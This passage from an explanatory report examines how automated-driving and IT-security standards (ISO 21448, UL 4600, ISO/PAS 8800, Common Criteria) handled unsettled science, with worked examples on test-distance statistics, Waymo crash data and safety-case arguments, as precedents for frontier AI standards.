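# Standardizing machine learning before the science is settled: precedents from automated driving and security evaluation

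## Background: standards, conformity and unsettled science

A technical standard is a published set of rules that many parties can apply repeatedly to a product, a process or a way of working. Standards specify the pitch of screw threads, the strength of seat belts and how laboratories calibrate their instruments. Committees usually write a standard once engineers know how to measure what it covers. In a few fields, however, they have written standards for technology whose safety or security nobody could yet measure well. The makers and regulators of advanced AI must now choose whether to do the same.

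### Who writes standards, and what conformity means

The official definition of a standard, in ISO/IEC's *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019), requires that a recognized body approve the document and that participants reach consensus. Consensus means general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and those who still object have a right to be heard but no veto. A note adds that standards should be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". Read strictly, the note would rule out a standard for anything researchers still dispute.

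The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. Its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic technology. Technical committees of experts draft ISO standards, and consumer representatives sit on national committees. In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), one of several regional bodies, develops some texts jointly with ISO. In the United States, the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) convenes its own panels. The panel for its autonomous vehicle standard included vehicle manufacturers, robotics and aviation specialists, insurers, government agencies, universities and a consumer advocacy group (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020). Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract cites them.

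Conformity means meeting the requirements in a standard. ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities — General vocabulary* (2004) describes the typical sequence for showing it, in which someone determines the product's characteristics, compares them with the specified requirements, and gives an assurance that they match. The maker can give that assurance in a declaration, or an independent body can issue a certificate. ISO does not certify anything itself, and its *Conformity assessment* refers firms to outside certification bodies. The first step is hard to complete if nobody knows how to measure the characteristic.

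### Requirements on products, processes and arguments

The value of a certificate depends on the kind of requirement behind it. A product requirement specifies a property of the finished product, such as the load a belt must hold. A tester can check this by pulling the belt and reading a gauge, without knowing anything about the manufacturer.

A process requirement applies to what the maker does, such as analysing hazards, reviewing designs, keeping test records and watching for incidents after sale. An assessor can confirm every step and still not know whether the product is safe, because a careful team can complete the whole process and miss something.

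A requirement on an argument obliges the maker to state a claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads", and to give the reasoning and evidence for it. Engineers call this structure an assurance argument. When the claim concerns safety, the argument and all its evidence form a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties a safety case to a particular application in a specified environment. The assessor has to judge whether the reasoning holds, and two competent assessors may well disagree about that, though they would rarely disagree about a gauge reading.

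Real standards mix the three kinds of requirement. A committee with a trusted test can rely on product requirements. Without one, it has to rely more on process and argument, and conformity then gives less information about the product itself.

### Three gaps in knowledge

Science can be unsettled in three ways that matter to a standards committee. Experts may lack an agreed measure of a risk, an agreed threshold for it, or proof that test results predict harm in use. They can close one of these gaps without closing the others.

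Any laboratory can measure a seat belt's breaking strength in newtons, but there is no comparable unit for a car's ability to detect pedestrians. A tester could count missed pedestrians per thousand camera frames, per encounter or per kilometre, by day or by night, with or without people who step out from behind a van. The choice might change which of two cars ranks higher.

Even if engineers agree on how to count misses, somebody must still decide how many are too many. For automated driving, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives "one accident per X km", derived from traffic statistics, as an example of a reasonable level of risk, but does not specify X. A laboratory could not supply that number alone, because ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts".

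Researchers must separately establish how well a test predicts harm. A gas cylinder that holds well above its working pressure in a test will very likely hold on a building site, because the same force acts on it in both places. Braking tests are less certain to carry over to the road, since a car that brakes for a dummy on a dry track at noon may not brake for a child in the rain at dusk. To establish the link, researchers need records from many vehicles over a great distance, with enough accidents to compare against the test scores, and a new technology has no such records.

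ISO 21448 covers functions that lack trusted methods of design and checking. It is not intended for existing functions such as airbags and dynamic stability control, for which "well-established and well-trusted" methods exist.

### Why machine learning opens these gaps

In conventional software, an engineer writes the rules, and a tester can compare the program with a specification. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers who train a model to detect pedestrians don't write down what a pedestrian looks like, and they couldn't do so completely.

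*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and regulation, traces much of the difficulty of verifying learned systems to unstated assumptions. Verifying a system means checking that it works correctly under stated assumptions. In a learned system, the assumptions are implicit in the architecture and training data, and the test data add more about where the system may operate. For example, a training set with very few wheelchair users contains an assumption about who crosses roads that no engineer wrote down or had a chance to reject.

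Testing a system on every possible image is infeasible. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, or roughly 10^24,082. Nearly all of these are noise that no camera on a street would record, but nobody can specify exactly which images a street will produce. Testers therefore use samples, which support conclusions about similar situations, but conditions on the road can drift away from those in the sample. Engineers can monitor a running system for unfamiliar inputs, but Ullrich and colleagues found it still unclear how such shifts, or biased and poor-quality data, affect safety in particular.

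Developers often fine-tune a model after its general training, which means training it further for a narrower task. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so according to the survey it makes all earlier proofs and validations of that model obsolete. Tested seat belt webbing, by contrast, keeps its strength when it is installed in a different car. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in late 2024 that the assurance methods then in use could not meet the challenges inherent in AI systems.

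Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, but it addresses a different problem, that of faults. These can be random, such as a failed chip, or systematic, such as a programming error. Engineers work out which hazards a malfunction could cause, set a safety goal for each, and design the system so that faults do not violate those goals. The method assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as designed. ISO 21448 states that the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

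The assumption that hazards come from faults is fair for power steering. It fails for a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat while its hardware and software work as designed. An engineer who applies ISO 26262 to that system finds no fault to fix. ISO says the causes of such hazards include failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, poor robustness to varied inputs, and unexpected decisions, and that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

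### Four precedents

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that remain when no part of a vehicle has failed. It began in January 2019 as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which is an explicitly temporary type of document. The PAS had to account for situations on the road that nobody had yet thought of.

UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety argument but sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the most recent.

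ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components in road vehicles, mainly those that use machine learning. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It is the newest of the four and still a provisional specification.

The Common Criteria are a framework for evaluating the security of IT hardware and software. They grew out of earlier American, Canadian and European criteria, according to *CC Documentation*, a US government history. ISO adopted them as ISO 15408 in 1999. Evaluators check a product against stated security requirements because nobody can measure its security directly.

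| Standard | Subject | First publication | Current edition, December 2026 | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Driving functions that can cause harm without a fault | January 2019, as a PAS | First edition as a full standard, June 2022 | Second edition, at working-draft stage since July 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products without human supervision | April 2020 | Third edition, March 2023 | UL accepts proposals for changes at any time |
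| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | December 2024 | First edition, December 2024 | ISO lists it for revision |
| Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) | Security of information technology | January 1996, version 1.0 for comment | Fifth ISO/IEC edition, May 2026 | Extension to AI functionality |

### Frontier AI and the question of timing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A lane-keeping system does one job on a known set of roads, but a frontier model may write software, answer medical questions or carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, and its developer cannot list its uses in advance. The question of standards has arisen because these models are already widely used, while their developers largely decide for themselves how to manage the risks. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how a company will handle severe risks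 from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these frameworks against principles from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It found low scores, which it attributed to the practice being new compared with industries that have decades of experience. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise found that developers and researchers had made comparatively limited use of established risk management. Standards committees have begun work on AI more generally. CCUF (2026), the forum of Common Criteria users, listed a new ISO/IEC project to extend the Common Criteria to AI functionality.

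A committee that writes a standard early may entrench weak practice, because it has little to write down except what firms do now. Once contracts, training courses and purchasing rules refer to the standard, they help keep it in use after better methods appear. The governing members of the Common Criteria issued a new version in 2022, but Common Criteria's *Publications* allows evaluations to build on requirement documents certified under the previous version until the end of 2027. This does not prove that the older version is weak, but it suggests how long a weak standard could remain in use.

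Early standards may also give buyers false comfort. A certificate shows that a product met certain requirements, but buyers may take it to mean that the product is safe. The introduction to the current Common Criteria, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026), cautions that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties "can result in meaningless evaluation results". It advises purchasers to look at what the evaluators examined and how. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page similarly treats certification as only one part of a wider risk assessment. This advice gives some protection to buyers who read it, but certificates are attractive largely because they let buyers skip such reading.

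Waiting also causes problems. Without a standard, firms share no minimum requirement, and a firm that pays for thorough testing competes with firms that do not, while customers struggle to tell them apart. Voluntary promises have not made up for the missing standard. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counted six developers, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had committed to publishing a safety framework and had not done so.

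Every firm also still judges its own work. The same study gave credit to companies that clearly stated a risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. A company could earn full marks on that criterion with a figure it chose itself, although other people would bear much of the harm. An early standard might still leave that choice to the company, as UL 4600 does by not setting an acceptable level of risk, but it could at least require firms to disclose their reasoning in a form that outsiders can compare.

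Which of these dangers is greater depends a good deal on how quickly a committee can replace a poor standard and how much force the standard has in the meantime. Ullrich and colleagues favour open standards that serve as guidelines without legal force and that committees keep improving. Such guidelines would do less damage if they were wrong, but a firm that disliked them could ignore them.

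## ISO 21448: safety when some hazards are unknown

ISO 21448 gives vehicle makers a procedure for finding and reducing the hazards that a driving function poses when it works as designed. Engineers can analyse and test the hazards they have thought of. For hazards nobody has thought of, the procedure relies largely on driving long distances and counting hazardous events, so much of what a manufacturer can prove depends on the distance driven and the number of events.

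### From a misread road sign to an injury

The standard describes an accident that occurs without a system fault as a chain of causes. ISO illustrates part of the chain with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it detects an imminent collision. On a highway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

The chain begins with a triggering condition, the circumstance that leads to the mistake, such as low sun on a sign at the edge of a bend. This condition activates a functional insufficiency, in this case a perception algorithm that is not accurate enough. The result is hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, which brakes although the road ahead is empty. The braking creates a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, because a vehicle behind could run into the car. If a lorry is following closely, the hazard and the situation together make a hazardous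 event. Harm, meaning injury to a person, occurs only if the lorry driver can't stop or steer away in time.

Engineers can break this chain by improving the perception algorithm, limiting how hard the system may brake, or letting it brake only when a second sensor confirms the detection. Most false braking injures nobody, so it is much more common than the injuries it causes, and testers can observe it sooner.

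A functional insufficiency can be in the system's specification as well as in its performance. ISO gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. Drivers can also contribute to harm by misusing the system. If a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car then misses a stop sign, the misuse is a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a hands-free system can't correct a steering error, even though falling asleep didn't cause it.

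*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. The paper proposes a definition derived by working backwards from harm. Without a definition, two manufacturers could count different events as hazardous and still report their rates in the same unit.

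### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples below are for emergency braking.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system brakes correctly for a stopped car | Engineers have seen the system brake for a certain sign in low sun |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested an odd-shaped trailer, and the system would handle it well | Nobody has tested an odd-shaped trailer, and the system would fail to see it |

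Engineers are meant to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas before release. They evaluate the risk of each known hazardous scenario and change the system until the risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through exploratory driving, simulation and analysis, and treat any they find in the same way. Some will remain undiscovered, and the manufacturer has to show that the car will encounter these rarely enough.

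*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. One common scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing at night, may carry more risk than a thousand rare ones, so a team that has fixed a thousand scenarios has not shown that it removed most of the risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios* takes the standard to require explicit evaluation of known scenarios and statistical testing for unknown ones.

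### From specification to release

Clauses 5 to 13 describe the procedure. Under clause 5, engineers specify what the function should do, the conditions in which it should operate, and its known limits.

Under Clause 6, the team identifies hazardous behaviours the specified function could show and the harm that could follow. It can drop a behaviour if people can generally control each resulting hazard or if no harm would result. The team keeps false emergency braking because drivers behind can't always avoid a collision. It then sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk.

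ISO 26262 grades hazards by severity, controllability and exposure (how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters). ISO 21448 reduces severity and controllability to a yes or no at this stage and omits exposure. Putze and colleagues thought this could count as a regression and found no general justification for it in the standard.

Under clause 7, engineers search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in sensors, planning algorithms and foreseeable misuse, then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. The estimated risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The second condition prevents a manufacturer from using a low average risk to other road users to justify a known danger to wheelchair users, for example.

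If the response is not acceptable, engineers can follow clause 8 and improve the system, restrict the function (for instance by lowering its top speed), hand control back to the driver, or make misuse harder. They then update the specification and repeat the analysis.

Clause 9 covers the choice of test methods and targets. Clause 10 covers the evaluation of known scenarios, starting with sensing, planning and actuation and ending with the integrated system. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, and its recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Under clause 12, the manufacturer reviews the results, argues that the function is safe, and recommends whether to release it. (UL 4600 is built around such an argument.) Clause 13 covers operation, when the manufacturer monitors vehicles in the field and checks, among other things, whether its risk estimate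 at release was accurate. ISO added this clause when it turned the 2019 provisional specification into a full standard.

These nine clauses take up only 37 pages, while the annexes of guidance take up 121, according to the ISO contents list. Even within the clauses, Putze and colleagues found mandatory "shall" statements only in the subsections on objectives, which they describe as abstract and unspecific. None of the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires a manufacturer to quantify risk, so two manufacturers could both conform after very different amounts of testing. In civil aviation, by contrast, engineers must show that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours.

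### From a tolerated risk to a test distance

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk considered reasonable. A validation target is the test result that a manufacturer takes to show that its system meets the criterion. Since ISO leaves the tolerable level of risk to society's moral concepts, the manufacturer has to justify its own number for each.

The standard lists several rationales for doing so. A manufacturer may aim for a positive risk balance, in which the system prevents more harm than it causes, or show that the system is at least as good overall as a comparable existing one. It may reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would far exceed the benefit, or compare the added risk with the natural death rate. These rationales could give different figures for the same car.

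*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the standard's example for emergency braking. In the example, false braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. An engineer calculates the limit by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers covered 600 billion km and had 300,000 such collisions in a year, the limit would be one false braking per 2 million km. The engineer can make the limit stricter with a safety factor.

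The limit can be converted into a test distance. Suppose society tolerates one severe injury per billion km, and that injuries occur independently at a constant average rate r. The probability of no injury over a distance d is then e^(−rd), which is about 5% when rd = 3. For a car exactly at the limit, that distance is about 3 divided by the tolerated rate, or 3 billion km. A worse car would be even less likely to cover it without an injury, so an injury-free test of that length gives 95% confidence that the car is within the limit.

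Few manufacturers could drive that far before a launch. An annex to the standard shortens the test by counting hazardous behaviour instead of injuries. Suppose that when the car brakes falsely, another vehicle is close behind in one case out of five. Its driver fails to avoid a collision in a quarter of those cases, and a fifth of the collisions cause a severe injury. Multiplying these fractions gives one severe injury per 100 false brakings. The tolerated rate of false braking is then one per 10 million km, and a test of about 30 million km with no false braking would be enough.

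The test often fails cars that meet the requirement. A car with half the tolerated rate of false braking has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million km without a false braking event, and even a car with a tenth of the tolerated rate fails about a quarter of the time. The tester can't extend the drive after a failure because, as Betschinske and colleagues note, this would raise the chance of passing an unsafe car. A tester who wants to allow one event must decide this in advance and drive about 47 million km.

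The shorter distance also depends on the figure of one injury per 100 false brakings. If the true figure were one in 20, the test would need 150 million km. The standard's example assumes that such figures are known from field data, but Putze and colleagues object that these figures depend on the system under test. For example, a car designed to follow other vehicles in traffic jams spends more time behind trucks than a car that avoids them, so it is more exposed to ice falling from their roofs. They also point out that several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same injury. If two behaviours each had half the tolerance, the required distance would double to 60 million km.

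The numbers are much larger for deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation for the United States. It starts from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

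Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same rule gives a lower minimum, about 4 million miles at the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before release, because real cars will have some failures and will then need far more test miles than the minimum.

Standards writers have not settled how much road testing to require. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of a related specification, ISO/TS 5083, proposed similar amounts for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over and for cars that the driver supervises constantly. The usual calculation would require an infeasibly long test distance for the more automated cars.

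### What robotaxi mileage now shows

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven about as far as RAND's minimum. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Earlier in the year, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace the total would have passed 350 million by early December.

The table compares the record through June with that of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

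| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |
| Death alone | No separate figure | No separate figure | Too few miles to tell |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference for the first three outcomes, but 271 million miles is barely enough to show a difference in deaths. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with none would only just reach 95% confidence. The data are also limited for some types of crash. Waymo counted 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Injury crashes in which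 one vehicle hit another from behind, which false braking can cause, were 48% less frequent than for human drivers, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections.

These are Waymo's own figures, but the crash counts come from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, and peer-reviewed journals have published its method. Comparisons with human drivers are difficult because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate its advantage.

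Other evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analysed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that these claims were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for bodily injury, and 86% and 90% lower when compared with newer human-driven cars with modern assistance systems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types among all companies that report to the regulator, a method that needs no mileage data,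 and its results agreed with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. It is now hard to dispute that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate, though the size of the difference is open to argument.

The results may not hold elsewhere. The comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas and excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare. None of these areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

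RAND's main point also still holds, because it was about proving safety before release, and Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether to release each version, then uses the crash record to check that decision. Under ISO 21448, the mileage belongs to the operation phase (clause 13).

### Hazards nobody has listed

A crash count is useful because it includes harm from causes nobody foresaw. If a fleet drives far enough on representative roads, the count gives an upper bound on the total risk from listed and unlisted hazards.

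The shorter test loses this advantage. A tester who counts false braking learns little about hazardous behaviours that are not on the list. The corrected formula that Putze and colleagues propose has the same limit. It adds up the probabilities of harm from every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, under the explicit assumption that harm arises in no other way. The sum therefore omits any harm from an unlisted hazard. Before release, a manufacturer can choose between a test that covers all hazards but takes too long and a shorter one that it can finish but that covers only the hazards its engineers thought of.

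Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related objection in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers often improve a car by driving it until something unexpected happens, fixing the cause and driving on. Koopman argued that this will stall if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of kinds, each extremely rare, together account for a large share of them.

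Two imaginary road networks show the effect. In both, a car meets an average of one dangerous surprise per million km. The first network has 10 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 10 million km, and the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion km. After 100 million km, a fleet will have met about 100 surprises in either network. In the first, these will almost certainly include every kind, so engineers who fix all 10 will remove the danger. In the second, nearly all 100 surprises will be of different kinds, so engineers who fix every one will eliminate only about 100 of the 100,000 kinds and reduce the rate of surprises by about 0.1%.

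A developer can get some idea from its own records of which network its roads resemble. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this kind of problem and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 200 surprises, and 50 of them were the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next will be of a new kind is 50 in 200, or 25%. If the fleet meets a surprise every 100,000 km, it should expect a new kind about every 400,000 km. After 100 million km, the estimate would be close to zero in the network with 10 kinds and close to 100% in the network with 100,000 kinds.

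One weakness of the method is that engineers decide what counts as a kind of surprise, so they can lower the estimate by using broader categories. A car that fails to notice an object may also not record a surprise at all. And the estimate doesn't predict how harmful the next new kind will be.

Waymo partly answers this objection by arguing that a fleet driving millions of miles a week regularly meets situations that are rare for one driver, and that its crash rate would be higher if the cars handled them badly. This is persuasive for injuries in its current cities, since even a heavy tail of surprises does little damage if the car slows down for most of them. The argument is weaker for deaths, on which the data are not yet conclusive, and for new places, where the surprises may differ. A fleet also shares its software, so one unlisted hazard, such as the first snowfall of a winter, could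 affect many cars on the same day. Calculations of required test distances assume that events are independent, which would not be true on such a day.

### Old mileage and new software

The same arithmetic assumes a constant rate, but developers change their software often. In principle, each change produces a different system, so evidence about the old version supports only a weaker claim about the new one.

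The effect depends on how strictly one applies this. If a company with Waymo's weekly mileage released a new version every six weeks, each version would drive about 24 million miles. That would be enough to test for a hazardous behaviour tolerated once per 10 million km, which takes about 19 million miles. But it would be less than a tenth of RAND's minimum for deaths, so every version would be replaced before it had driven far enough to meet that minimum.

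In most of its research, Waymo pools the miles driven by all its releases, because smaller samples have less statistical power. It notes that researchers have long grouped different versions, and even different manufacturers, when studying features such as automatic braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to test whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it can't show that the latest release is as good as the average of its predecessors. The old evidence probably still applies after a change to the booking screen, but it may not after the perception model is retrained, for the reasons Ullrich and colleagues gave about fine-tuning.

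Engineers can recover some of the old evidence by running new software on recorded sensor data. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a version of this for emergency braking, which uses recordings from earlier systems to help estimate how often a false collision prediction leads to false braking. They consider the method unfinished because nobody has established how to prove that the old recordings represent what the new system will encounter. Recordings also can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the new software had steered differently.

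### Ways to need less driving

Developers have several other ways to reduce the test-driving distance or find hazards sooner. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten methods of reducing test driving, and they acknowledge that their assessment was subjective. They found that every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

One of these methods uses redundancy. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors missed the pedestrian zero, one and two times. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the car as a whole misses a pedestrian is about 1.1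 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss, or 100 times as much data.

Nearly all of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, but fog could blind a camera and a laser sensor together. If the 1,000 encounters contained no joint failure, the rule of three would still allow a joint failure rate of up to 0.3%, almost 300 times the calculated probability. Engineers can defend the assumption with physics, since a camera, a laser sensor and a radar work differently, but they must have thought of the conditions that affect more than one. Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO 21448 for suggesting that manufacturers break a risk limit for the whole vehicle down into targets for components while staying vague about how.

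Another approach uses scenario databases. Developers collect situations from traffic, group them into classes and test new software against each class. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how a team can divide its overall acceptance criterion into separate targets for such classes and check each in simulation, on a track or on the road. A database makes testing repeatable and keeps old failures from returning unnoticed, but it can't by itself show how much of real traffic it leaves out. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

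Engineers can also use simulation to test scenarios that no fleet has recorded. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used one language model to write unusual scenarios and a second to criticise them. They ran the scenarios in a simulator, and the system then varied the ones that caused problems or explored new ones. It found more hazards than the baseline methods. Such a search can turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones quickly and without endangering anyone. Its results can't show how often hazards occur, though, because a language model doesn't generate scenarios at the frequency they occur on the road. The simulator also has to reproduce the conditions that cause errors in the real sensor. If its designers never modelled glare from a wet road, no number of simulated trips will reveal a failure caused by it.

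Limits on the operational design domain remove hazards without anyone having to identify them. BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so it never encounters a junction, and a collision at that speed is less likely to be fatal. The limits also make the system less useful, so developers try to make them no tighter than necessary. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested a learned driving model under increasing sensor noise and found that a single noise limit was too cautious for four of six scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe failures, but leaves open how to derive that cap from a level of risk that society accepts.

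Once cars are on the road, field monitoring can catch hazards that every earlier method missed, and it works faster for large fleets. A hazard that occurs once per 10 million miles would appear about every two and a half weeks in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take almost six months to encounter it once. The larger fleet also exposes more people to the hazard while engineers recognise the pattern and correct the problem, unless the company stops the cars first.

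## UL 4600: requiring a safety case instead of a test score

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety argument itself, which ISO 21448 treats as one step toward release. To conform, a company writes a safety case for its driverless vehicle, and assessors check that the case covers the topics listed in the standard and that its reasoning holds. When the first edition appeared in 2020, Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case."

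UL 4600 grew out of a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. UL did not prescribe sensors or a test method for driverless cars because developers had not agreed on either.

### The parts of an assurance argument

An assurance argument breaks one broad claim into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to carry visitors along 2 km of private road between the car park and the main entrance. The shuttle's safety argument might contain these parts.

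| Part | Role | In the shuttle's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that needs support | The shuttle is acceptably safe on this route |
| Context | Conditions and definitions that give the claim its meaning | Private road, up to 20 km/h; "acceptably safe" means no more injuries per trip than with the staffed minibus it replaces |
| Sub-claims | Narrower statements that together should establish the claim | The shuttle stops before it reaches a person in its path; it stops safely after a fault; it stays on its route |
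| Evidence | Tests, analyses and records behind the lowest sub-claims | In 600 trials on the route, the shuttle detected every dummy at least 12 m away |
| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without proving it | The tyres grip well enough to brake at 2.5 m/s² |
| Defeater | A reason why the argument may fail | Wet leaves halve the grip every autumn |

The sub-claims need checking as a set, because they could all be true while the main claim is false. The shuttle could stop for every pedestrian and still injure standing passengers by braking hard, a risk that none of the three sub-claims covers.

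The sub-claim about pedestrians depends on a calculation. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels 2.2 m during its 0.4-second reaction time and another 6.2 m while braking, for a total of 8.4 m. It detects people at 12 m, which leaves a margin of 3.6 m. A reviewer who has worked at the hospital for years then points out that fallen leaves make the route slippery. If leaves halve the grip, the braking distance doubles and the total rises to 14.6 m, so the shuttle would hit a person it had detected at 12 m. The 600 trials did not reveal this problem because the engineers ran them in June.

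More trials in June would not help. The engineers have to change either the shuttle or the claim, and they decide to limit the speed to 15 km/h from October to December, which cuts the stopping distance on wet leaves to 8.6 m. This changes the context of the claim and adds an assumption to the argument, that leaves fall only in those three months. A September storm could make that assumption false, so the hospital also has a groundskeeper inspect the road every morning.

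Other defeaters attack the evidence. If all the dummies stood upright, for example, the trials reveal little about a visitor who has fallen over.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as trees in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles contain the claims, parallelograms show how a claim divides into sub-claims, and circles at the bottom contain the evidence. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note that claims near the bottom may fail fairly often without an accident, because other safety measures and margins contain the problem, while failure of the top claim invalidates the whole safety case. The diagram helps reviewers find unsupported claims but doesn't show them which branches are missing, so the shuttle's tree would have looked complete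 even before anyone mentioned leaves.

### A list of topics with graded obligations

Most of UL 4600 is a list of things a safety case should address. Koopman described it to Mobility Engineering as a collection of "Did you think of that?" questions. The questions even cover lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt.

Chapters 5 to 17 contain numbered clauses, each with more detailed "prompt elements" below it. Ratiu and colleagues explain that each prompt element is either mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, or is a pitfall, which describes a known mistake. A company must cover every mandatory prompt in its safety case. It may omit a required prompt that is incompatible with its product, such as one on machine learning for a vehicle that uses none. It may omit a highly recommended prompt if it records a reason. Recommended prompts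 are optional.

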